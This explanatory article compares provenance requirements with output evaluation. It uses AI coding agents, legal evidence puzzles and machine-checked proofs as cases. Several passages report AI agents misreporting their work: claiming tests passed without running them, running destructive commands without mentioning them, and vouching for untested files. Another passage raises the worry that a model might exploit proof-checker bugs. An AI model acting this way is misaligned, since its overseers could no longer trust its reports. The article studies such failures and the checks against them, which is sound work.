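# Provenance requirements for AI outputs: accepting only claims tied to a verifiable source event

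## What a provenance requirement is

A provenance requirement is a rule that an institution accepts a claim only if a record ties it to a dated real-world event (the source event). The usual alternative is output evaluation, in which a person, test or program (the grader) examines the claim itself and accepts it if it seems accurate, good or plausible enough. Insurers, courts, scientific journals and software firms use both, in different mixtures. Examples of provenance requirements include US Medicare rules that tie a paid diagnosis to a patient's visit and schemes that require a signed receipt for each action an AI agent takes.

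For example, an AI coding agent, a program that edits files and runs commands for a developer, might finish a job and report, "I ran the tests and they passed." One checker reads the report and the code, finds both convincing, and accepts the report. A second checker opens a log that the agent could not write to and accepts the report only if the log shows the test run, however good the code is.

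Such reports are sometimes wrong, and the measured rate depends on which faults are counted. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the preceding conversation and tool records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%). Inventing an action seems to be much rarer. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, while only 3.8% misstated whether or when an action took place or what it changed. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, compared agents' final messages with their command logs and counted three faults together: claiming that tests pass without having run any, running a destructive command without mentioning it, and editing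 files while saying almost nothing. Most of the fourteen configurations never did any of these, but Google's Gemini CLI did one of them in five of its eighteen runs.

### The two acceptance rules

Write $c$ for the claim. Output evaluation has the form

$$\text{accept } c \iff \text{score}(c) \ge t$$

where the score is whatever the grader produces (a mark, a probability, a pass or fail) and $t$ is the threshold. The grader may look beyond the wording. It can read the code or re-run the tests, and this is still output evaluation, because the grader is finding out whether the claim holds up and has no need of a record of what happened earlier.

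A provenance requirement has the form

$$\text{accept } c \implies \exists r:\ \text{authentic}(r) \wedge \text{kind}(r) \in K \wedge \text{link}(r, c)$$

In words, the institution accepts $c$ only if some record $r$ meets three conditions. The record must come from the recorder it names and be unaltered since, it must describe an event of a kind on the institution's list, $K$, and a stated connection must link it to $c$. The arrow points only one way, so the record is necessary but may not be enough. An institution can still reject a claim with a perfect record because a grader scored the claim badly.

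The agent's sentence in the example contains two statements. "The tests pass" is about the current code, and anyone who has the code can check it by running the tests. "I ran the tests" is about a past event, and running the tests again can't show whether the agent ran them before. A developer who only wants working code may care little about the second statement, but it may matter a good deal to one who is paying for testing or deciding how far to trust the agent's next report.

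Output evaluation accepts a convincing claim with no record and rejects a weak-looking claim with a good record, while a provenance requirement does the reverse. Neither formula includes whether the claim is true. The score estimates that, and the record is evidence of an event that may or may not support the claim.

A claim must be stated precisely before anyone can apply the second rule to it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, asks for four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the decision rule. "Our agent is safe" fails because it specifies none of these. A firm could instead claim that in March its agent emailed attachments to outsiders only as version 3 of its policy P-7 allows. That claim can pass once the firm also names the records and the decision rule.

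### The four parts of the rule

Every provenance requirement must specify what event a claim needs, who records the event, what links the record to the claim, and what happens when there is no proper record.

The event may be a visit, a measurement or a tool call (an AI agent's use of another piece of software). The rule's author also has to decide how direct the evidence must be. In one case from Yang and colleagues, a coding agent reported that a standard installation command had generated a file. The log recorded that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded, but no later entry showed the file itself. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. The researchers' automated detector flagged it because nobody had checked that the file was there. The claim would satisfy a rule that requires only a record of the installation, but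 not one that requires a record of the file itself.

The recorder is whoever or whatever writes the record. SLSA's *Build*, part of a standard for the security of software packages, sorts packages into levels largely by how hard it is to forge the record of how they were made. At level 1 a record exists, but forging it is trivial. At level 2 a hosted build platform generates and signs the record. At level 3 the platform must also keep its signing keys out of reach of user-defined build steps. The log that the coding agent could not write to also keeps the evidence out of the control of the party making the claim.

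The link is the stated connection between claim and record, such as a visit number on a bill or the exact position of a quoted passage in a document. If the link is loose, a genuine record can be attached to the wrong claim. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) observes that an AI agent's citation and its activity log can each be valid while belonging to different claims or different runs. The paper's receipts bind the claim, the source passage and the run together, so moving any one of them elsewhere makes the check fail.

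The exception route is the procedure by which a claim without a proper record can still count. Records can disappear for innocent reasons. In a case Zhao constructed for teaching, one hour of an authorization server's log is lost in a storage migration, and nobody can tell whether a person had approved an email sent in that hour. Zhao calls the case "undecidable" because the approval may have happened even though the record doesn't show it. An institution deciding whether to pay needs a more definite answer. It might refuse, or it might accept a sworn statement, a supervisor's signature or a fresh test in place of the record. In the formula, an exception route adds "or $c$ qualifies for an exception" to the right-hand side. The institution will refuse some true claims if it has no exception route, but a route open to anyone who asks makes the record optional.

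### Integrity, completeness and support

A record can fail on integrity, completeness or support while meeting the other two, as the test log shows. Integrity means that nobody has changed the record since it was written. Completeness means that every event that should have been recorded was. Support means that the recorded event gives good reason to believe the claim linked to it.

| What fails | Example |
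|---|---|
| Integrity | An engineer tidies the date format in an old log. Every run is still there and the passing run still backs the report, but the file is no longer the one the recorder wrote. |
| Completeness | The log is unaltered and the passing run backs the report, but two earlier failed runs never reached the log. |
| Support | The log is unaltered and lists every run, but the passing run tested last week's version of the code. |

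Failures of support are easy to find. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that rebuilt a plugin and ran a start-up test, which passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the program would start without hanging. But the test had used a stand-in for the program's actual services, and the program hung when the user tried it again. Another agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check, but that check showed an older version of the software. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a similar case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final program file that differed from every version the model had run.

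How much completeness matters depends on the form of the claim. One good entry is enough to support "I ran the tests and they passed", but supporting "No test failed" or "a person approved every email" requires assurance about events that might be missing. Zhao points out that one unapproved email, together with a complete list of approvals, is enough to contradict the claim about every email, whereas supporting that claim takes evidence that would have exposed any unapproved email.

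Auditors also distinguish completeness from occurrence, which requires that the recorded events happened. If a recorder writes down an imaginary visit and nobody changes the entry afterwards, the record still has perfect integrity. The formula guards against this only through the choice of recorder.

### Hashes, signatures, timestamps and hash chains

Four technical tools recur wherever institutions keep records of this kind, and all four mainly serve integrity.

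A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces digests usually written as 64 characters. The Secure Hash Standard from NIST, the US standards institute, calls a function secure when nobody can feasibly find a message that fits a given digest, or two different messages that share one. Changing even a comma in a file will almost certainly change its digest, so a checker who记录 a log's digest can hash the log again later and compare the two digests to see whether the log has changed. This works only if whoever might alter the log cannot also alter the checker's copy of the digest.

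A digital signature also ties a record to a signer, who holds a private key and publishes the matching public key. To sign a record, the signer hashes it and combines the digest with the private key. The checker hashes the record again and uses the public key to test the signature against the new digest. If the test succeeds, someone holding the private key signed exactly this text. The signature does not show that the text is true. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper about the memory of AI agents, lists honesty and accuracy among the things that authenticating a source does not establish.

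A trusted timestamp is evidence that a piece of data existed before a particular time. In *RFC 3161*, the internet standard for the procedure, Adams (2001) describes a third party, called a Time Stamp Authority, that issues this evidence. The applicant sends the authority a digest of the data, and the authority adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result. A nurse who writes up Monday's visit on Friday and has the note stamped that day can show that the note existed by Friday, but the stamp is not evidence of anything that happened on Monday. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes that each piece of evidence come with a statement of its assumptions and what it does not establish.

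A hash chain protects a sequence of entries. Each entry's digest covers the entry and the digest before it:

$$d_i = H(e_i \,\|\, d_{i-1})$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry and the bars mean "joined to". If someone edits entry 3, digest 3 changes, which changes digest 4, and so on to the end. Anyone who kept a copy of the last digest will notice. But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate everything from entry 3 onwards, so the chain binds its own writer only if an outsider holds a recent digest, known as a checkpoint.

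Even then, a chain can't show that an entry was never written. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both approved. In the other, it sends the same two and a third without approval, and leaves the third out of its log. The logs, signatures and checkpoints are identical, so no procedure that reads only the log can tell the histories apart. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on real software by adding a hash chain to the log of a coding agent's harness (the program that runs the agent and records what it does). They made the harness falsify the log in 28 runs, omitting a reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half, and the chain verified every time.

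### A shared vocabulary, and another meaning of the word

*PROV-DM* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, defines a general vocabulary for records of origin, with three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity takes place over time and uses, changes or produces entities. An agent is whatever bears responsibility for an activity or an entity, such as a person, a company or a piece of software; the term is not specific to AI. In the testing example, the test run is an activity, the code and the results are entities, and the coding program is an agent.

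The standard also distinguishes using something from deriving from it. If a painter mixes a colour while making a picture but never puts it on the canvas, the painter has used that paint in the activity that produced the picture, but the picture does not derive from it. A record can therefore show that a claim and a source were part of the same piece of work without showing that the source influenced the claim. The vocabulary also does not certify that a record is true. The documentation for prov, a software library built on the model, explains that a record captures someone's account of what happened, and that two conflicting accounts can both be valid entries.

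In discussions of AI, "provenance" often refers instead to a label showing that a machine produced a piece of content. The EU's AI Act now requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. According to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Such a mark shows that a machine made the content, but not whether the content's claims are tied to a real event. A properly marked AI report can describe tests that nobody ran. Content that needs no mark can still have a verifiable source, such as a hand-typed bill for a well-documented visit.

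The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) comes closer to the sense used here. It writes specifications for attaching a verifiable history to photographs, video and other media, and its tools rely on hashes and signatures. Its guiding principles limit verification to checking that the statements in the history belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with. The principles exclude any judgement of whether the history is "good" or "bad", and viewers decide whether to accept a picture. A newspaper that refused to print any photograph without such a history would be imposing a provenance requirement.

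## The case for accepting only claims with a source event

A newspaper that refused every photograph without a verifiable history would reject some genuine pictures, perhaps including the only one of an important event. Supporters of such a rule have to show that it is worth this loss. Their simplest argument is based on the number of false claims that arrive.

### Volume

Suppose an insurer uses a grader that passes every true claim and 5% of false ones. If it receives 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones, it accepts 1,050, of which 50 are false, which it can probably tolerate. Now suppose AI makes plausible false claims so easy to write that 100,000 arrive. The same grader passes 5,000 of them alongside the 1,000 true claims, so five out of every six accepted claims are false. To get back to 50 false acceptances, the insurer would need a grader with an error rate of 0.05%, a hundred times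 lower, and it would need an even lower rate if the volume rose again.

With $N$ false claims and an error rate of $f$, the grader passes about $fN$ of them, and nothing limits $N$. A provenance requirement does impose a limit. If there are $E$ recorded events and each can carry at most $k$ claims, then

$$\text{accepted claims} \le kE$$

however many arrive. If the insurer's doctors made 1,000 visits and each visit can support one bill, the insurer will never pay more than 1,000 bills.

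This is useful only if $k$ is small. In the table, each of the 1,000 events already has one true claim tied to it, and false claims fill the remaining capacity.

| False claims arriving | Passed by the 5% grader | Room at 1 claim per event | Room at 3 per event | Room at 10 per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0 | up to 1,000 | up to 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0 | up to 2,000 | up to 9,000 |

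At three claims per event, the source rule's worst case is much worse than the grader's when 1,000 false claims arrive, and is better only above 40,000. At ten per event, it is worse in both rows. These are worst cases, because each false claim still needs a link to some record, and an institution can also use a grader. Still, the argument depends on a tight limit on claims per event and on someone counting them. Events must also stay scarce, and they won't if staging one is as easy as writing a claim.

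Some fields meet these conditions more easily than others. One visit can reasonably support one bill for a visit, but it might support several diagnoses, and a log of one test run can support any number of claims about the code. Even a limit of one claim per event doesn't ensure that the right people get paid, because a false claim filed first for a visit blocks the true one. Capping the insurer's losses achieves less than ensuring accuracy, but it is still useful when claims take almost no effort to make.

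### Polishing the claim

The 5% figure assumes that claimants send in what they have and leave it there. A claimant who can see the grader's verdicts, or build a copy of the grader, can do better. Suppose someone writes 20 versions of one false claim, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

This overstates what blind retrying can achieve, because real versions aren't independent. A grader that spots the flaw in one draft will often spot it in the next. But an optimiser (any person or program that keeps changing something to raise its score) finds out which details, phrases and tone raise the score and keeps them, rather than retrying blindly.

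Rewording a claim does not change what happened. Suppose a claimant writes "I ran the tests and they passed" but never ran them. If the claimant cannot write to the log, the log will show no test run, however many times the claim is redrafted.

The protection covers little beyond the event itself. The claimant still chooses which real event to cite and how to describe its significance. Coding agents seem to exaggerate results far more often than they invent actions, so a source rule works best against polished wording when the claims are narrow. "The test suite passed at 14:02 on this version" gives an optimiser much less room to exaggerate than "the program is now reliable".

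### The gatecrasher

Both arguments so far depend on the grader making too many mistakes. Legal philosophers have a puzzle in which the evidence is very probably right but relying on it still seems wrong. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, Blome-Tillmann traces the puzzle to Jonathan Cohen, who published it in 1977.

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses a version of the gatecrasher case in which 1,000 people attend a stadium event but only ten bought tickets. The organisers sue one spectator, John. They can prove he was there but have no evidence of how he got in. On these numbers, the probability that he gatecrashed is 99%, and a civil court in Britain or the United States normally requires only more than 50%. Yet most people who consider the case think the court should not find against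 John on this basis, even though they would accept a video of him climbing the fence that was no more reliable than the statistics. Blome-Tillmann points out that if the organisers could win this case, they could win the same case against everyone in the stadium, including the ten who paid.

The video records a source event. The 99% is an estimate of how plausible the claim is, and it would be the same for any spectator.

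In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) uses two cases to suggest what is missing. In one, a taxi drives Mrs Smith off the road at night, and all she can show is that Red Cab operated six in ten of the cabs in town. In the other, Tice and Simonson independently fire at a man they both hate, Tice with 95 pellets and Simonson with five. A single pellet kills him, and the probability that it was Tice's is 95%. Thomson expects her readers to be uneasy about convicting Tice of murder, and she suspects that they want evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact at issue. If a witness says the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain why it looked that way. The share of red cabs in town has no such connection with this accident.

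Thomson calls such evidence individualised and argues that it offers a kind of guarantee. If the redness of the cab caused the testimony, the jury is not right by accident. She does not say that it is more likely to be right, and eyewitnesses can be less reliable than a good statistic. A jury that convicts Tice on the pellet count may well be correct, but if so, it is in her words "just luck for the jury". She has considerable sympathy with the view that imposing a penalty in this way is unjust even when the defendant did it.

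Thomson's test supports part of a provenance requirement but is looser, because some statistics and some evidence from before the event can pass it. If the racial make-up of a firm's workforce differs widely from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the figures and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening that became a drunken brawl, the party would help explain why a red cab crashed, and Thomson counts it as individualised evidence. An institution that demanded a record of the crash itself would reject evidence of the party.

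### Incentives

Enoch and colleagues begin with a different test, which they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. Someone who infers from million-to-one odds that their lottery ticket lost would believe the same if it had won. Someone who read the winning numbers in a newspaper would probably not, even if the overall chance of error is also one in a million. The court's finding against John fails the test because, if he had been one of the ten who paid, the court would have seen the same percentages and reached the same verdict. A court relying on a video would probably not have found against him if he had paid.

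They deny that their own account justifies the courts' practice. They ask readers to choose the criminal courts under which their children will live. System A convicts only on evidence of the philosophically better kind, while System B is less strict about the kind of evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They call choosing A "an objectionable kind of epistemological fetishism". If refusing statistical evidence leads to more mistakes, it must have some practical benefit that makes up for them.

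The benefit they propose is better behaviour, an idea they adapt from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. Imagine John at the gate, deciding whether to buy a ticket. His purchase would lower the share of gatecrashers from 99% to 98.9%. If courts convict on that share, they will convict him whatever he does, and so "he might as well go ahead and gatecrash". For a penalty of size $S$, the incentive to comply is roughly

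$$S \times \big[P(\text{penalty} \mid \text{breach}) - P(\text{penalty} \mid \text{compliance})\big]$$

and under the base-rate rule both probabilities are close to 1, so the difference is close to zero.

With a camera that identifies 70% of the people who climb the fence and wrongly picks out 1% of those who pay, the difference in brackets becomes 0.69. On the day, the camera misses 297 of the 990 gatecrashers, whereas convicting everybody gets only ten cases wrong. But although relying on the camera leads to far more mistakes, it is the only rule that gives John a reason to buy a ticket. If people respond to it, there will be fewer gatecrashers next week, and the 99% figure will no longer be true.

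The same reasoning applies to payments. Suppose 99% of scheduled home visits take place, and an insurer pays for every scheduled visit. Nearly every payment will be correct, at least at first, but the nurse has no financial reason to turn up. If the insurer pays only when there is a record of the visit, the payment depends on the visit. This is probably the best argument for a provenance requirement, because it holds even if the grader is accurate.

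This argument applies only to graders that judge a claim by what similar claims are usually like. A grader that accepts a visit note because it resembles genuine visit notes is in roughly the same position as the court with the percentages. A grader that re-runs the tests is different because it will fail broken code. Its verdict depends on what the programmer did, so the programmer has a reason to write code that works.

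### Objections and replies

Blome-Tillmann challenges both the sensitivity test and the causal test with two new gatecrashers. Sarah is walking to the pub when she sees people climbing into the stadium and joins them. The only evidence against her is a photograph of her inside and the fact that 70% of those attending gatecrashed. Had she not gatecrashed, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her, so the finding against her is sensitive. But the evidence seems no better than the evidence against John. Hannah climbs the fence first and the crowd copies her, so if she hadn't climbed it, nobody would have and there would be no case. Her case is also a problem for the causal test, because her own act produced the statistic that the organisers use against her.

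In *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, Enoch and Spectre reply to related worries by saying that the court should assume the offence and the trial both took place, keep everything else much as it was, and ask whether it would have acquitted an innocent defendant. On this test, Sarah is in the stadium with a ticket and the court would still have found against her, so the finding is insensitive after all. The test also seems to handle Hannah's case, if we assume the other gatecrashers are still there. It also fits the incentive argument, which is about the choice people face once they are at the gate, not whether they become football fans.

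Blome-Tillmann's other main objection is that courts sometimes blamelessly convict an innocent person because strong evidence misled them. A sensitive belief has to be true, and an offence that never happened cannot have caused any evidence, so on either test it seems that a court which convicts an innocent person cannot have met the standard of proof. Thomson can reply that she requires a criminal jury to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that it has a guarantee, and a jury can reasonably be sure of that and be wrong. The incentive argument avoids the problem more simply, because it requires penalties to depend on conduct in general, and an occasional honest mistake by a witness does little to change that.

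Enoch and Spectre have given up hope of a test without exceptions. They say that sensitivity explains people's reactions in central cases, and that the incentive argument would stand even if another theory explained those reactions better. Fratantonio, in *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes*, is pessimistic about solving the puzzle from a purely epistemic perspective. This matters less to anyone designing a payment rule, because the practical case doesn't rest on a definition of individualised evidence.

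A more damaging objection is that some people can never get the right kind of evidence. In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross describes workers who developed mesothelioma, an often fatal disease, after several employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. According to a popular medical theory at the time, a single fibre could cause the disease, so one employer was responsible, but nobody could establish which. If courts strictly required individualised evidence, all these claims would fail, however negligent the employers had been. English courts eventually made exceptions, beginning with *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*. Ross argues that justice in some civil cases requires courts to rely on bare statistics, even at a substantial risk of error, because otherwise the injured person gets nothing.

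Courts rely on statistical evidence more often than the gatecrasher literature might suggest. Sridharan (2025), in *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts*, discusses lawsuits over harmful substances, where American courts accept statistical proof that a product caused an illness. In one case, the Texas Supreme Court gave the example of a condition that affects six in 1,000 people who never took a certain drug. If nine in 1,000 people who took it have the condition, the drug probably didn't cause any given case. If more than twelve do, it may be more likely than not that it did. The claimant must then rule out other plausible causes of her own illness, but she need not produce evidence of the drug acting in her body. Sridharan argues that neither the causal test nor the sensitivity test can explain why courts accept this.

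Incentives may also favor liability based on statistics in these cases. A factory owner who knows that no victim will ever be able to trace a disease to the factory has little reason to pay for filters. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan (2021), in *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law*, argue that Enoch and his co-authors are wrong about incentives in some important ways, and that harmful substances make a much better incentive-based case for such liability than the standard bus example, in which the only evidence is a company's share of the local buses.

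The stadium case seems to differ from the asbestos cases in whether anyone could have made the record. The evidence scholar Ronald Allen objects that the gatecrasher story is unrealistic, and asks why nobody in it kept a receipt. Enoch (2021), in *How to Theorize about Statistical Evidence (and Really, about Everything Else)*, replies that the story leaves out such details on purpose, and that Allen must still say whether the two kinds of evidence differ when all else is equal. That reply is fair as philosophy, but Allen's question is the right one for the stadium's managers, who can issue tickets, announce that anyone inside must be able to show one, and stop relying on the percentages. No employer could have recorded each asbestos fibre a worker inhaled. A provenance requirement is much easier to defend where people can easily record the event when it happens and know in advance that they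 will need to. Where they can't, refusing to count unrecorded claims mostly protects whoever did the harm, unless there is a good way to allow exceptions.

### Someone who answers for the claim

The remaining argument is about responsibility, and it also draws on Thomson, who contrasts saying "it is highly probable" with saying "I know". Someone who says "I know" gives their word and invites the listener to rely on it, and the more the listener stands to lose, the surer the speaker has to be. If a friend asks whether there is cold chicken in the icebox, the speaker can answer from memory, since a mistake would only mean a short walk for the friend, but if a mistake would be terrible, the speaker should get up and look.

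A nurse who signs a record of a visit vouches that she was at a certain address on Tuesday morning, knowing that an insurer will pay because of it. If the record is false, the insurer knows whom to question and about what. Suppose instead that the insurer accepted the bill because a program estimated a 97% chance that it was genuine. If the bill turns out to be false, the program's supplier can say that about three in every hundred such bills will be, and that this was one of them. The insurer can still pursue whoever sent the bill, but nobody has vouched that a particular visit took place on a particular day.

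Enoch and colleagues describe the same difference in how people react to error. The natural response to a misleading base rate is "you win some, you lose some", but when a witness turns out to be wrong, people want to know why. The philosopher Martin Smith has built a theory of justification on this contrast. Silva's *Legal Standards of Proof* (2025) discusses cases in which purely statistical evidence has the feature that Smith reserves for the better kind of evidence, so the distinction isn't perfectly sharp.

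Enoch and colleagues doubt that courts should care, for its own sake, whether an error would call for an explanation, since an error that calls for none harms its victim just as much. Institutions that handle many claims have a practical reason to care. If an insurer discovers that a nurse invented one visit, it has grounds to check the other 200 she recorded. Engineers can also study a grader's errors and sometimes find a pattern, but an error that is simply one of the expected three in a hundred doesn't help them find others.

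Accountability for a record requires a person or company that can bear the consequences if the record is false. A program that writes a log cannot pay a refund or lose a licence, so its operator has to take responsibility for the log. Even a valid signature is of little use if the company that held the key has since closed. An insurer that wants someone to be accountable for its records therefore needs a contract or a law that names who pays when one of them is false.

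## The case for judging the claim itself

A rule that rejects undocumented claims will reject some true ones without anyone examining them. Jeremy Bentham argued in *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827) that courts should almost never accept this loss, and should exclude evidence only if the delay and expense of obtaining it would probably outweigh its value. The judge or jury should hear everything else and decide how much each item is worth. Lawyers call this approach free proof.

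Bentham had in mind the rules of the English civil courts of the 1820s, which generally barred testimony from the parties and from anyone else with a financial stake in the result. Judges assumed that such people would lie. Some would have, but a judge who knows about a witness's stake can allow for it. Excluding the witness deprives the judge of the testimony altogether, and in many disputes the only people who were there have a stake in the result. Parliament removed most of these bars in 1843 and 1851.

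He applied the same test to a rule that most lawyers still defend, which stops a lawyer from revealing what a client has confessed. Bentham imagines somebody objecting that "to betray a trust is treachery", and asks what harm would follow if clients knew that their lawyers could testify. Guilty clients would confide less and get less help, which did not trouble him. (Innocent clients often have awkward facts to discuss too, so he probably dismissed this rule too quickly.)

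Bentham still saw a use for records. The *Rationale* covers how to register births, deaths and marriages, and it says courts should accept "makeshift evidence", such as hearsay, when they can't get anything better. On this approach, a missing record is a reason to give a claim less weight.

The principle is harder to apply to an insurer with a million bills, which can't spend an afternoon on each one as a judge can with a witness. Bentham's exception for delay and expense therefore covers far more of the insurer's work than the judge's. Someone could fully accept free proof and still conclude that examining each bill costs more than it is worth.

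### Origin and truth

A point of logic also supports Bentham, because a claim's origin does not settle whether it is true. Philosophers call the mistake of thinking otherwise the genetic fallacy. A habitual liar can report a real visit, and an honest nurse can sign a record with the wrong date.

Origin can still be evidence, but it matters less as the check on the claim itself improves. Write $V$ for the result of checking claim $c$, and $r$ for the record of where it came from. If the check is good enough to settle the question, then

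$$P(c \mid V, r) = P(c \mid V)$$

and the record adds nothing.

A defender of source rules can accept all of this, because refusing to count a claim is not the same as calling it false. Sometimes the source event is also what the claim is about. If a nurse bills for a visit on Tuesday, the bill is correct only if the visit happened, so nobody can check the bill without finding out about the visit. The logical point is strongest for claims whose truth doesn't depend on any past event, most clearly those in mathematics.

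### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take in several numbers and return the same number of outputs, each calculated by a polynomial. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If it is a nonzero constant, the map is reversible close to every point, and the conjecture was that another polynomial map must then reverse it everywhere.

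In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that this was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes the post as very casual. Alpöge had used the AI model Claude Fable 5 to find this map:

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so nothing can reverse it. A reader with a pencil can confirm the collision. The point $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ goes there at a glance, because every term containing $x$ or $y$ vanishes. For $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, both $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ equal $-\tfrac12$, and the three outputs are

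$$-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14, \qquad -\tfrac{12}{8}+\tfrac{39}{8}-\tfrac{27}{8} = 0, \qquad 2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2} = 0$$

The determinant takes longer to check by hand, but Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short Mathematica code that verifies the example. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the whole argument in Isabelle, a proof-checking program. Their entry, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, is dated the day of the announcement.

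In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao called checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was harder, because 1,299 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel for a map of this degree, and Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find one that worked. Readers can check the result without knowing how Alpöge and the model found it, and a complete log of their conversation would not make the arithmetic any more certain.

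A couple of days later, Cook asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Claude replied that no counterexample existed and asked whether Cook had a source. Asking for a source was reasonable because Cook's question didn't include the map. If it had, it would have been better for Claude to do the calculation.

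### A proof with no paper

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. He developed the proof with Claude and released it without a paper, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that if the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms "regardless of how the proof was found".

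A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, the main volunteer groups behind Lean, certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one stated in Mathlib. Several checkers, written by different programmers in different languages, then accepted the proof.

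Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat this check. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, posted the files with instructions and reported that the fastest checker took under four minutes on 64 processor threads. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo and published the scripts. Sutherland's page does include SHA-256 digests, but they are there to let people confirm they are checking the same file.

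The arguments for a source rule are much weaker here. When the grader's error rate is practically zero, a flood of false proofs would waste computer time but do little other harm. Better wording doesn't help a false proof either, and Alpöge admitted that his own code was full of junk, though it compiled. He also had an obvious stake, since, as Maier notes, the announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. People commented on the timing, but it had no bearing on whether the proof was right. Others can run the proof themselves, so nobody has to vouch for it.

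Alpöge had also written that a prose version ran past 250,000 pages. Commentators repeated the figure, and one mathematician found it more surprising than the proof. On 23 November Alpöge said it had been a joke, according to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026), which summarises an article in Numerama. Anybody could check his theorem, and it was true. But people believed the page count on his word, though it described his own unpublished work and had no record behind it.

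### What a proof checker leaves open

A computer can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it does. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His two lines of code appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ makes the statement false. A user can also mislead readers on purpose by redefining the natural numbers or their arithmetic and then "proving" something that only looks like Fermat's theorem, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains.

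Here too, the linked source may not support the claim. OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, 290 of which came with Lean code. Buzzard says that in around 38 of those cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a hurried reader could assume so.

Reading the formal statement can be slow. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

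The checkers can also contain mistakes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, partly because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen a model try this unprompted, but wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. That checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

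A verified proof does not give anyone an explanation, either. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expected the "digestion process" to take some time, and Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the argument from end to end. A readable proof may still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared, written by another mathematician without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, records that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

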